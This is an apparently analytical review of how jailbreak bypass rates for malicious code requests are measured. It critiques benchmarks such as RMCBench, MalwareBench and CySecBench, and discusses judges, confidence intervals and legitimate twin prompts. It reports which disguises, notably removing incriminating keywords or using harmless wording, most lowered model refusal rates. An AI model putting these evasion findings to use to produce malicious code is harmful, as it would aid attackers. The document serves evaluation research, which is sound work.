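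This calculation assumes one disguised version per request. If a request has several, their results aren't independent, so the analysis has to treat them as a group.

CIRCLE, the set of resource-exhausting tasks for hosted code interpreters, illustrates how hard it is to pair prompts correctly. For *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) wrote 60 "direct" prompts and 60 "indirect" ones. Each indirect prompt appears with 20 openings that give an innocent reason, such as tuning a company's servers, which brings the total to 1,260 prompts. The direct and indirect prompts contain different tasks, although Young and Moody's summary suggests that each task comes in both phrasings. For example, one direct prompt has the model convert random numbers back and forth for a minute or two, while one indirect prompt has it create a million data columns and report the memory used. If a model refuses one and not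 the other, the reason could be the phrasing or the task.

Chua tested seven models from OpenAI and Google, all from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current products behave. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of the prompts and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. Because 95% of the prompts are indirect, these rates are close to those for indirect prompts alone. Chua concludes that indirect phrasing substantially weakens the models' defences, but the results don't support this for every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused none of the 60 direct prompts, so its few refusals were all of indirect ones. With only 60 direct prompts, each refusal changes a model's refusal rate for direct prompts by 1.7 percentage points.

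A properly paired version would present every task three times, once with a hostile purpose, once with no stated purpose, and once with an innocent reason. Comparing the last two would show whether the innocent reason makes any difference.

It is also debatable whether the CIRCLE prompts are malicious. Chua calls the direct ones explicitly malicious, but the published example states no hostile purpose, and Chua kept all the prompts within these interpreters' usual limits to avoid real damage. A model that runs a heavy but limited calculation for a customer may be behaving correctly, so a refusal rate of 7.1% isn't obviously too low.

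### Adding legitimate twins

A legitimate twin is a request that the developer permits but that resembles a malicious one as closely as possible. Twins reveal whether a system refuses anything that sounds like security work. JailbreakBench has 100 benign counterparts for its 100 prohibited behaviours. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5-Codex suggests that low-level kernel engineering, which is work on the core of an operating system, is a good source of twins for malware because it may involve similar techniques.

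The tester should disguise the twins too. If a model refuses a malicious request in Welsh, it may have recognised the request, or it may simply be refusing anything about security in Welsh. A Welsh version of the twin helps to distinguish the two. It also shows whether the model understands the disguise at all, since a model that can't follow the harmless version probably can't follow the malicious one either. Each item in the test set then has four versions:

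| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A tool to take another company's website offline: the model should refuse | The same request in Welsh: the model should refuse |
| Legitimate | A tool to test how much traffic one's own website can take: the model should help | The same request in Welsh: the model should help |

A malicious prompt and its legitimate twin are hardest to write when only authorisation separates them. The two prompts may then differ only in a claim to have permission, which the model can't verify. If the tester treats that claim as enough, the test rewards models that comply with anyone who makes it, but otherwise it rewards models that refuse honest professionals. Where a developer offers verified access, a better test is to send the same prompt from a verified account and an ordinary one.

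### Holding back a secret part and restricting access

The tester should keep a random part of the set secret. Once prompts are public, a developer may train a model on them, either deliberately or because they are in text collected from the web. The model's score then improves even if its guardrail is no better at recognising new requests. A gap between the public and secret scores can reveal this. The prompt bank paper cites a study in which the accuracy of individual guardrail models fell by more than fifty percentage points between public test prompts and new attacks. The new attacks may also have been harder, so training on the public prompts may not explain the whole drop.

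All four versions of an item have to be in the same part of the test set, either public or secret. Otherwise, a developer who trains on a public plain request has already seen the content of its secret disguised version. The secrecy is also limited, because sending the secret prompts to a commercial model reveals them to its provider.

Restricting access to the rest of the set slows its spread into training data and makes it harder for people who want malware to get disguises that work, but it also means fewer outsiders can check the labels. Young and Moody plan to publish the labels and code for their prompt bank, while researchers will have to apply for the prompts.

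Their review states that none of the thirteen existing sets restricts access, but it contradicts itself about MOCHA, the set that splits tasks over several messages. It lists MOCHA as open in one place, but elsewhere it describes the release of the test prompts as "gated" and says the 10,084 training prompts are available only on request. In one place the claim covers only access at first release, so the restriction may have come later, though the review doesn't mention this. It is safer to say that at least one of the thirteen now restricts access.

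OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards, and Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking without its prior authorisation. Testers should therefore get permission before sending disguised requests to either company's models.

The provider's account restrictions can also distort the results. If an organisation's traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily revoke its access to certain models, after which requests to them return errors. A test script that counts every response without code as a refusal would then make the model look extremely safe. The tester should record errors separately and occasionally send a harmless request to check that the account still works.

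## Judging whether a response is a bypass

After collecting the responses, the tester decides which are bypasses. A few hundred requests, each disguised in ten ways, produce thousands of responses per model, so testers usually use a program or another model as the judge. The measured bypass rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the guardrail.

The table shows how three kinds of judge would probably treat five possible responses to the prohibited request from the last section, which asked for a tool to take another company's website offline.

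| Response | List of refusal phrases | Model that reads the response | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | Refusal | Refusal | Nothing to run |
| The same sentence, then a working program | Refusal | Could go either way | Bypass |
| A vague essay on why websites become overloaded | Bypass | Probably harmless | Nothing to run |
| A convincing program that crashes at once | Bypass | Probably a bypass | No effect |
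| A few garbled words | Bypass, or a refusal if the judge treats very short responses as refusals | Probably harmless | Nothing to run |

Whether a program that crashes counts as a bypass depends on how the tester defines harm. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judged whether the model had complied, so their human labellers could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the criterion that defines success from the judge that applies it. They argue that a judge's accuracy is meaningless until researchers write the criterion down, which they seldom do in jailbreak studies.

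### Matching refusal phrases

A simple program can judge responses by searching each one for phrases such as "I cannot" and counting any response without them as a bypass. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same response. But the program counts an essay that avoids the question as a bypass if it contains no refusal phrase, and counts a harmful answer as a refusal if the model apologises first. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared this kind of phrase matching with the majority vote of three experts. The two methods agreed on about 80% of responses, and phrase matching wrongly flagged 23% of those that weren't jailbreaks.

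Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, scored the same responses with a rule that matched phrases and with a model that read them. They sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts came in equal numbers from five families: direct requests, role play, hypothetical scenarios, attempts to override the model's instructions, and obfuscation. They covered violence, self-harm and privacy violations as well as cybercrime, so the results concern harmful requests in general and not only code.

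The phrase rule counted a response as a refusal if it contained a listed phrase or had fewer than 50 characters. The content judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, labelled each response as harmful, partly harmful, confused or a refusal. The main bypass rate includes both harmful and partly harmful responses.

| Model | Phrase rule | Content judge, harmful or partly harmful | Content judge, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
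| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the weakest of the seven models under the phrase rule, and far worse than its predecessor, Llama-3-8B. The two were about equal under the content judge. Much of the gap arose because the phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, while at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals had curly ones, so the rule counted them as bypasses. Counting those 49 as refusals would lower the model's bypass rate to 53 of 250, or 21.2%.

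The length rule also caused errors. When a model failed to decode a scrambled request and wrote a long, confused reply, the rule counted the reply as a success. It would have counted a garbled reply of 40 characters as a refusal.

For Mistral-7B, the phrase rule gave a much lower rate than the content judge. Niloy and Rahaman don't explain why, but perhaps the model often included a warning that matched the list and then answered anyway. The two judges' averages over all seven models are close, at 27.0% and 29.1%, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. A tester who compared only these averages would think the phrase rule was reliable.

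Obfuscation, which in this study covers only altered characters, encodings and other languages, had the highest rate of the five families. The content judge labelled 62.3% of responses to obfuscated prompts as harmful or partly harmful, with rates for individual models between 56% and 72%. But it labelled only 7.1% of these responses, about 25 of 350, as fully harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave one fully harmful answer across all 250 prompts, so nearly all of its 60% rate for obfuscation comes from partly harmful answers.

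The content judge, Phi-4, was also one of the seven models under test, so it judged its own responses. It received only the first 500 characters of each response, and a program could easily start after that. Niloy and Rahaman already had the judge's results when they decided to count partly harmful responses, and they haven't yet validated the judge against human labels. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. These problems make the study weak evidence about which model is safest, though it is good evidence that the ranking of models depends on the judge.

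### Models as judges

Some model judges are classifiers trained to label responses, and others are ordinary chat models instructed to grade them. Both require one extra model call per response, and a commercial provider may object to the material. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because submitting harmful requests for judgement often led to account suspensions.

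Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared one classifier and three small chat models with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 responses. Precision is the share of responses the judge labels harmful that are actually harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge finds. The bypass rates in the last column are calculated from Gao's figures.

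| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

So the same responses give a bypass rate anywhere from 3% to 53%. The chat models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a better grader would probably miss less. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* cites a comparison in which GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations correlated with the reference labels at 0.59, slightly better than the median human annotator at 0.51. The classifier also had an advantage, because these 596 responses come from the set its developers built to validate it.

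The HarmBench classifier did much worse in a study by Schwinn and colleagues, who had people label more than 6,000 responses and then tested four safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. On responses to undisguised requests, the classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another, where guessing would give 50%. The people had labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, so the subset left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. "Coin flip" is therefore too harsh a description of these judges over a whole test, but it may be fair for the doubtful responses, which matter a lot for the bypass rate.

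Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors enter the rate:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Here the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags. In their example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If it flags 90% of the first system's harmful responses and 30% of its harmless ones, it flags 60% of that system's responses overall. If the figures for the second system are 76% and 16%, it flags 46% overall. The second system then looks considerably safer, even though the two are equally safe.

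False positives inflate the measured bypass rate most when the guardrail is good. The HarmBench classifier flagged 16% of the harmless responses in Gao's set. With the same error rates, a system with a true bypass rate of 2% would have a measured rate of about 18%. The error would probably be smaller in practice, since most responses from such a system are plain refusals, but it could still be larger than the true bypass rate.

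Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works on Gao's own data, where it lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. It works less well on the well-guarded system, where it would only lower 18% to 15%, because precision depends on how many of the responses are harmful. It also can't correct for a judge that misses most of the harmful responses. Solving the formula for the true rate works better, but the tester needs error rates measured on similar responses.

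Judge errors matter especially for disguised requests, because some disguises make the main model write strange or empty text, which judges don't handle well. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that flagged responses containing only an end marker. If a judge errs more often on responses to disguised requests than to plain ones, the disguise will seem to work better than it does. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each jailbreak method.

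### Panels of models and Fleiss' kappa

A tester can also ask several models to label each response and take the majority label, as MalwareBench does with three judges. This multiplies the number of model calls, but the majority label can still be right when one model makes a peculiar mistake. The prompt bank paper cites evidence that panels of smaller models from different companies do better than a single large judge.

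Testers often report how well a panel agrees as Fleiss' kappa, which Young and Moody recommend but found in none of the thirteen test sets they reviewed. It compares the agreement among the judges with the agreement that chance would produce. In this invented example, three judges label six responses:

| Response | Harmful labels | Harmless labels | Pairs of judges that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
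| B | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| F | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |

The observed agreement is 14 of 18 pairs, or 0.778. Nine of the 18 labels are "harmful" and nine are "harmless", so two labels drawn at random would match with a probability of 0.5² + 0.5², which is 0.5. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement:

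κ = (0.778 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the scale most researchers use, 0.56 is "moderate".

Kappa is hard to interpret when almost all the labels are the same. Suppose three judges unanimously label five responses as harmless and split two to one on the sixth. They agree in 16 of 18 pairs (0.889), but the agreement expected by chance is 0.895, so kappa is −0.06. The same thing happened when the prompt bank's panel sorted prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. The majority label was "code" for all 473 prompts from *RMCBench*, yet kappa for them was −0.001. A good guardrail produces mostly refusals, so a tester should also report the raw percentage of agreement.

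The formula for kappa doesn't use the correct labels. If responses A and B are convincing programs that do nothing, all three judges are wrong about both, and kappa is still 0.56. Schwinn and colleagues found that, for some kinds of request, four real judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels. When the other three were all wrong about a response, the fourth judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. If their mistakes were independent, it would have stayed near its usual 50% to 60%. Presumably the judges learned from similar data and react to the same surface features.

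Disagreement among judges is more useful because it shows which items need a closer look. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which describes an enlarged version of the prompt bank, relabelled the old prompts with five new models and reports a kappa of 0.77 for the new panel. For CySecBench, the most contested source, the old and new panels disagreed on the same prompts that had split the judges within a panel. A tester could accept the panel's unanimous labels and send the split cases to a person, but should also have someone check a sample of the unanimous ones.

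### Human experts

Human labels are the usual reference for every other judge, but they are expensive. Schwinn and colleagues labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid a labelling service for 4,272 more. They had to skip the responses that their first judge marked safe, because one of the attacks they studied makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. As a result, they can't tell from their data how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

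Human annotators make some of the same mistakes as automated judges. Gao had two annotators label 80 responses that an automated judge had passed even though they contained harmful material. The annotators disagreed about five, and in two of those an opening refusal had misled one annotator. Code is even harder to judge, because people without security training may not recognise a dangerous function or notice that an alarming one doesn't work. For most testers, the best use of experts is to have them label a random sample of responses, including some that the automated judge labelled harmless. The testers can then use the experts' labels to measure the judge's errors.

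### Running the code

Even an expert who reads a program may be wrong about what it does. Running the program in isolation can settle the question. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this with agents built on 19 models. Those models are now old, so the bypass rates are out of date, but the method is still useful.

In RedCode-Exec, the larger part of the set, an agent receives one of 4,050 risky instructions and works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Guo and colleagues supplied what each task needed, such as files, running processes and mock websites. They first ran the risky code without an agent to confirm that it worked and that their check detected its effect.

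When the agent has finished, a script written for that task examines the agent's reply, the output of the code and, where it matters, the state of the container. If the agent was told to delete a file, the script lists the folder to see whether the file is gone. If the agent was told to read a file, the script searches the output for a word from that file. The result is a rejection, an execution failure or a success.

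A judge that reads only text can't reliably tell an execution failure from a success. An agent may report that it deleted a file when the command failed, or delete the file and barely mention it. An execution failure doesn't show that the guardrail worked, because the agent didn't refuse. Guo and colleagues suggest that some agents had low success rates on operating-system tasks partly because the tasks were difficult. A more capable model with the same guardrail might succeed at them, so a tester should report refusals, execution failures and successes separately.

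The method takes a lot of work, since each task needs its own environment and check, and a script detects only the effect its author anticipated. A success isn't always malicious, because some of the 25 scenarios involve running code with an ordinary bug, such as a missing default case. Those scenarios are closer to the insecure-code problem than to a bypass.

Whole malicious programs are harder to check this way because they can do so many things. For the 160 malicious functions in RedCode-Gen, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each program included every component in the description, used a compiler to see whether it ran, and submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. GPT-4o scored 69.4% for accuracy with GPT-4 as the judge, but only 3.8% with VirusTotal. They concluded that model-written malware was still far behind human-written malware.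 But antivirus products are best at recognising malware they already know, so they may have missed new programs that worked. The share of working malware could be well below 69.4% and well above 3.8%. Judging in stages, as JAWS-Bench does, at least distinguishes between complying with the request, producing usable code, and doing the harm.

### What a report must state

A reader can check a bypass rate only if the report gives the standard of harm, including how the tester scored partial answers and broken code. The tester should fix this standard before scoring anything. The report should also give the full phrase list if the judge matches phrases, or the version, instructions and settings if the judge is a model, and state how much of each response the judge received. If the tester ran the code, the report should say what the environment contained and what the tester checked for.

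The tester should report the judge's precision, recall and false positive rate with the bypass rate. These should be measured on responses from the same test, separately for each model and for plain and disguised requests. The tester should also say how many responses people labelled, what expertise the labellers had and how often they agreed. The report should count refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers, confused output and technical errors separately, so that readers who define a bypass differently can recalculate the rate.

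Repeated attempts can also inflate the success rate, because many studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts succeeds. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as bypasses and the tester tries each request 50 times, about 40% of requests will produce at least one false success, assuming the errors are independent.

Finally, the tester should store all responses in full and let vetted researchers rescore them, even if they are too dangerous to publish. Niloy and Rahaman didn't keep the full responses, so nobody can rescore them completely.

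## What the measured bypass rates show for single requests

Three studies published between October 2024 and mid-2025 measured how language models respond to malicious coding requests sent in a single message. They tested only models from early 2025 or before, so the rates describe products that the large providers have since replaced.

| | *RMCBench* | CySecBench | MalwareBench |
|---|---|---|---|
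| Published | October 2024 | January 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Models | 11, released 2022 to 2024 | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, versions not named | 29, mostly from 2024 or earlier |
| Malicious requests tested | 473 | 500 or 1,000 | 320, each in 11 disguises |
| Plain versions of the same requests | No | No | Yes, with results for 12 models |
| Main result | Models refused 28.7% | Bypass rates of 17.4%, 65.4% and 88.4% | Models refused 49.65% of disguised requests |

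The three main results can't be averaged or ranked. Young and Moody, whose review covers all three sets, did not pool refusal rates because the prompts and judges differ too much for a combined rate to be interpretable. Comparisons within each study are more useful, especially those that change little besides the wording of a request.

### Taking out the incriminating words

For *RMCBench*, Chen and colleagues collected malicious programs from public code repositories, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what each one does, and corrected the summaries by hand. They turned these into requests at three levels. Level 1 requests contain a malicious keyword. Level 2 requests describe the behaviour without the keyword, often by giving its definition instead. Level 3 requests put a level 2 request inside a published jailbreak template.

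| Prompts | Number | Average refusal rate, 11 models | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, with keywords | 80 | 60.80% | 75.0% |
| Level 2, without keywords | 102 | 28.43% | 35.3% |
| Level 3, with a template | 100 | 36.18% | 56.0% |
| Completing malicious code | 100 | 15.36% | 13.0% |
| Translating malicious code | 91 | 7.29% | 4.4% |
| All | 473 | 28.71% | 35.7% |

The overall rate of 28.71% depends heavily on this mix. Two-fifths of the prompts supply malicious code, which the models seldom refused to work on, and the rate for level 1 prompts alone was 61%. The models also varied a lot. Llama-2-13B refused 48.8% of all prompts and Tulu-2-13B refused 3.0%, while ChatGPT-4 ranked sixth. Nine of the eleven were open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, small even by 2024 standards.

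All eleven models refused fewer level 2 requests than level 1 requests. The refusal rate fell by an average of 32 percentage points, though the requests at the two levels were for different programs.

MalwareBench avoids this problem because Li and colleagues also sent its 320 requests in plain form, though they published the plain results for only 12 of their 29 models. On those 12, the average refusal rate was 61.1% for the plain requests and 34.1% for the same requests in harmless wording. (The second average is calculated from their figures for each model.) The rate fell for all 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 76% to 50%) and OpenAI's o1-preview (from 70% to 53%).

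Two studies with different weaknesses found drops of 32 and 27 points, which is fairly good evidence that models of that period relied a good deal on incriminating words.

But some of the drop may be legitimate. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the harmless wording leaves out the one detail that made the request malicious, and a network administrator could honestly send what remains. Helping with the reworded version may therefore be the right response to the information given. The study doesn't show how many of the 320 reworded requests lost their malicious content in this way, so a tester who reuses the method should check each reworded request.

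The *RMCBench* bypass rates are probably too high. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 label all 5,203 responses as refusals, bypasses or unclear, and then labelled 269 of them by hand. ChatGPT-4 found 195 bypasses in this sample and the researchers found 171, mainly because ChatGPT-4 counted 27 unclear responses as bypasses. If it overcounted at the same rate throughout the study, the corrected overall bypass rate would be roughly 60% instead of 69%. The refusal rates are more reliable, since ChatGPT-4 found 65 refusals in the sample and the researchers found 60. Chen and colleagues report a weighted accuracy of 96.2% for ChatGPT-4, but by their counts it agreed with them on 237 of the 269 responses, or 88%.

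One of their findings about long inputs also looks like a mistake. They conclude that models refuse less often as the supplied code gets longer, and give percentages for six ranges of length. For code completion, these run from 65.68% for the shortest prompts to 0% for the longest. But the six percentages add up to 100%, as do the six for translation, so they must be each range's share of all refusals rather than refusal rates. That share depends on how many prompts the range contained.

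The translation results weakly suggest that models refuse some longer prompts more often. Chen and colleagues report that prompts in two of the longer ranges, which together run from 1,500 to 2,500 tokens, made up 12% and 5% of the data but 22% and 10% of the refusals. Models apparently refused these prompts nearly twice as often as average. The numbers are small, but the study does not support the claim that long files weaken a guardrail.

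### Other disguises compared with plain requests

MalwareBench also reports results for the same requests when they were put into ciphers, rare languages or invented scenes. The averages below are calculated from the published rates for the 12 models that also have results for the plain requests.

| Version of the request | Average refusal rate, 12 models |
|---|---|
| Plain | 61.1% |
| Harmless wording | 34.1% |
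| Rare language | 48.9% |
| Word-substitution cipher | 52.3% |
| Invented scene | 52.4% |
| Another cipher | 80.5% |
| All 11 disguises | 53.5% |

The second cipher raised the refusal rate by 19 points, and only one of the 12 models, DeepSeek-R1, refused less often with it. Across all 29 models, the refusal rates were 31.92% for harmless wording and 45.71% and 72.97% for the two ciphers. At least for these models, making a request look ordinary worked better than making it look strange.

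Answer quality widens this gap. Li and colleagues scored refusals 0 and other answers from 1 to 4, where 1 means irrelevant or incoherent and 4 means a detailed answer with well-developed code that does what the request asked. Dividing each method's average score by its share of answers that weren't refusals gives the average score of those answers, which is 3.3 for harmless wording and 1.6 for the second cipher. When the model didn't refuse a request in that cipher, most of its answers were therefore probably of little use, perhaps because it couldn't follow the request.

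Together, the 11 disguises lowered the refusal rate across the 12 models from 61.1% to 53.5%, but two models refused disguised requests more often than plain ones. Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate rose from 25% to 40%, and o1-preview's from 70% to 77%. These averages understate the risk because someone who wants malicious code would not pick a method at random. The refusal rate for the least-refused method is a better guide. When the wording was harmless, both of these models refused less often than they did for plain requests.

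The abstract gives a much larger effect, with refusals falling from 60.93% to 39.92%. Li and colleagues kept both figures in the version published in July 2025. The first is close to the 61.12% in their results for plain requests, but the second doesn't match anything else in the paper. In their main results, refusals of disguised requests average 49.65% over the 29 models. Elsewhere they report that these refusals fell to 51.50% for models specialised in code and 41.47% for general models, and no weighted average of those two can be as low as 39.92%. The best single figure to use is 49.65%, with a note that it is an average over three judges.

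The average scores also contradict the introduction's claim that most models gave answers with the top score of 4 to more than half of the malicious requests. A model that did this would average at least 2, but only seven of the 29 models reached that average on disguised requests, and only two of the 12 on plain ones. With an overall average of 1.45, at most 36% of the disguised requests can have received a top-scoring answer.

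### How far the three judges moved the result

Li and colleagues had three models judge the same answers. The average refusal rate across the 29 models tested was 45.05% when GPT-4o was the judge, 63.20% with GPT-4o-mini and 40.68% with Llama-3.3-70B. This spread of more than 22 points is larger than the effect of most of the disguises.

The judges disagreed mostly about weak models. The refusal rates they measured for o1-preview were within about three percentage points of each other, but for CodeGen-Multi, which has only 350 million parameters, they were 43%, 81% and 40%. Li and colleagues explain that small models tend to respond to malicious requests but often produce irrelevant output, and GPT-4o-mini may have counted much of this as refusal. CodeGen-Multi's average refusal rate of 55% therefore doesn't show that it has a guardrail.

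Three experts labelled 300 of the responses, which gives some idea of which judge was closest.

| Judge | Agreed with the experts | Counted another answer as a refusal | Missed a refusal | Measured refusal rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.67% | 7.33% | 3.00% | 45.05% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.00% | 24.67% | 1.33% | 63.20% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.00% | 3.00% | 10.00% | 40.68% | 47.7% |

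The two kinds of error that Li and colleagues call false negative and false positive rates must be shares of all 300 responses, because they add up to 100% with the agreement in each row. The last column therefore gives a rough correction, which subtracts the answers a judge wrongly counted as refusals and adds the refusals it missed. If the 300 responses were typical, the models refused between 40% and 48% of the disguised requests, slightly less than the published average.

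The choice of judge could reverse the overall effect of the disguises. On the 12 models with plain results, the refusal rate for disguised requests was 47% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, 49% with GPT-4o and 64% with GPT-4o-mini. The plain rate was 61%, but Li and colleagues don't state which judge produced it. Compared with that rate, the 11 disguises together lowered refusals by 14 points using Llama-3.3-70B's figure but raised them by three using GPT-4o-mini's. The choice of judge is less likely to explain all of the drop for harmless wording, because that drop is large.

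### Three commercial systems and one disguise

In *CySecBench*, Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2025) tested commercial systems mainly by disguising malicious requests in a setting that seems legitimate. The bypass rate was 17.4% for Claude, 65.4% for ChatGPT and 88.4% for Gemini. They don't name the versions, but they consulted a model ranking in November 2024, so the systems probably date from around then.

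There was no baseline test of the plain requests, so the rates show how often each system gave a harmful answer to the disguised requests, but not how much the disguise contributed. The disguise made little difference if Gemini would have answered 80% of the plain requests anyway, but it defeated the guardrail almost completely if Gemini would have refused nearly all of them.

Some of the prompts are also faulty. OpenAI models generated them from a list of 657 terms for attacks, and filtering left 12,662. When Wahréus and colleagues reviewed 500 at random, 29 weren't malicious or made no sense. If 29 of 500 tested prompts had the same faults, excluding them would put Claude's rate between 12% and 18%, depending on how many of them it had answered. Many of the remaining prompts are knowledge requests, which makes the rates harder to interpret.

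GPT-4o-mini, the judge that agreed least with the experts in MalwareBench, rated each answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a bypass, and an answer about cybersecurity could get a 5 only if it contained executable code. This standard is strict because it excludes detailed malicious explanations that contain no program, but the judge read the code without running it.

The average ratings give an estimate of how much the bypass rate depends on which ratings count as a bypass. Claude averaged 2.00, which is 1.00 above the minimum. The 17.4% of answers rated 5 account for 0.696 of that (4 × 0.174). The remaining 0.304 must come from answers rated 2, 3 or 4, which make up 10% of the total if all of them were rated 4 and 30% if all of them were rated 2. Counting every answer rated above 1 as a bypass would therefore raise Claude's rate from 17% to between 28% and 48%. The same calculation puts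 ChatGPT at 80% or more and Gemini at 96% or more. Claude still has the lowest rate of the three but looks much less secure.

### How precise the rates are

A different set of similar prompts would have given somewhat different rates. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate for about 95% of random samples. For a rate p measured on n requests, the simplest formula is:

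p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Wahréus and colleagues give two different sample sizes. Their text describes testing the first 100 prompts from each of ten categories, for a total of 1,000, but their results table lists 50 per category, for a total of 500. The smaller number is more likely, because all three rates are multiples of 0.2%, as they must be with 500 prompts. If there were 1,000 prompts, that would happen by chance only about one time in eight.

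For Claude's bypass rate of 17.4% on 500 prompts, the formula gives 0.174 ± 0.033, or about 14% to 21%. With 1,000 prompts, the interval would be about 15% to 20%. The intervals for ChatGPT (61% to 70%) and Gemini (86% to 91%) are far from Claude's and from each other, so the differences between the three are very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

The formula assumes that the prompts are a random and independent sample, which is doubtful here. Wahréus and colleagues took the first prompts in each category. They had asked for 50 prompts on each term, and an average of about 19 remained after filtering. If the file is still in its original order, the first 50 prompts in a category may cover only about three terms. A model that refuses one prompt about a particular attack will probably refuse the next one too.

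Statisticians correct for this with a design effect of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. Wahréus and colleagues don't report ρ. If it were 0.1, groups of 19 would have a design effect of 2.8, and the 500 prompts would be equivalent to about 179 independent ones. Claude's interval would then be about 12% to 23%.

The simple formula is also unreliable for rates close to zero, which are the ones a good guardrail should have. When Wahréus and colleagues tried an adapted version of their disguise on the 520 general prompts in AdvBench, Claude's bypass rate was 0.96%, or five prompts. The simple formula gives a range of 0.1% to 1.8%, while the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small counts, gives 0.4% to 2.2%. If a test finds no bypasses, a rule of thumb is that the true rate could still be as high as about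 3 divided by the number of requests, or 0.6% for 500 requests.

A confidence interval covers only sampling uncertainty, not the judge's errors, flawed prompts or later changes to the model. For MalwareBench, these other errors are much larger. With 3,520 disguised prompts, the simple formula gives an interval of less than two percentage points either side for any one model, but the three judges differ by more than 20 points on average.

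### Why the rates don't reveal the filter

Wahréus and colleagues also inferred from their results how the three companies' filters work. They suggest that Gemini's filter mainly recognises intent and doesn't analyse the harm in the output deeply. They attribute Claude's low bypass rate to a "fundamentally different approach", possibly with several layers of semantic analysis, and think OpenAI may have calibrated ChatGPT's safeguards differently for different areas of security.

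They had only the answers to go on, and an answer is the combined result of several layers. Suppose the main model refuses a share r of the disguised requests, separate filters block a share f of the rest, and the judge gives the top rating to a share q of the answers that the user receives. The bypass rate is then:

(1 − r) × (1 − f) × q

Many combinations give the same result. The four invented systems below all have Claude's bypass rate and are compatible with Claude's average rating of 2.00.

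| System | Model refuses (r) | Filters block from the rest (f) | Top rating among answers received (q) | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong refusal training, no filter | 65.2% | 0% | 50% | 17.4% |
| No refusal training, strong filter | 0% | 65.2% | 50% | 17.4% |
| Some of each | 41.0% | 41.0% | 50% | 17.4% |
| Weaker refusal training, poorer answers | 55.0% | 0% | 38.7% | 17.4% |

The first system has no filter, so a low bypass rate can't show that a company's filter uses deep semantic analysis. A high rate can't show that the filter is shallow either, because Gemini may have had no filter for this kind of request on the API that the researchers used, or one with a high threshold for blocking. A company can also run different filters on its API and its consumer app.

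A user may also be unable to tell from a refusal's wording whether it came from the main model or a filter, because the provider can replace a blocked answer with a standard apology or have a second model write one. Differences in bypass rates between subjects are just as ambiguous, because the refusal training and the filter could each have had more examples of one subject than another.

Li and colleagues make a similar inference about training. CodeLlama-70B refused 77% of disguised requests, while the newer Llama-3.3-70B refused only 40%. Since Meta's report on the Llama 3 models also presents the safeguard model Llama Guard, they suggest that engineers may have paid less attention to the main model's safety once external checks were available. This is possible, but the refusal rates don't measure what the engineers paid attention to. The 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama refused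 only 48%, so whatever made the larger model refuse so often wasn't common to the whole series.

When Wahréus and colleagues used o1-preview to improve their prompts, malicious prompts often produced an error message about OpenAI's policies instead of an answer. This suggests that something other than the main model stopped the requests, although how that check works is unclear from the message.

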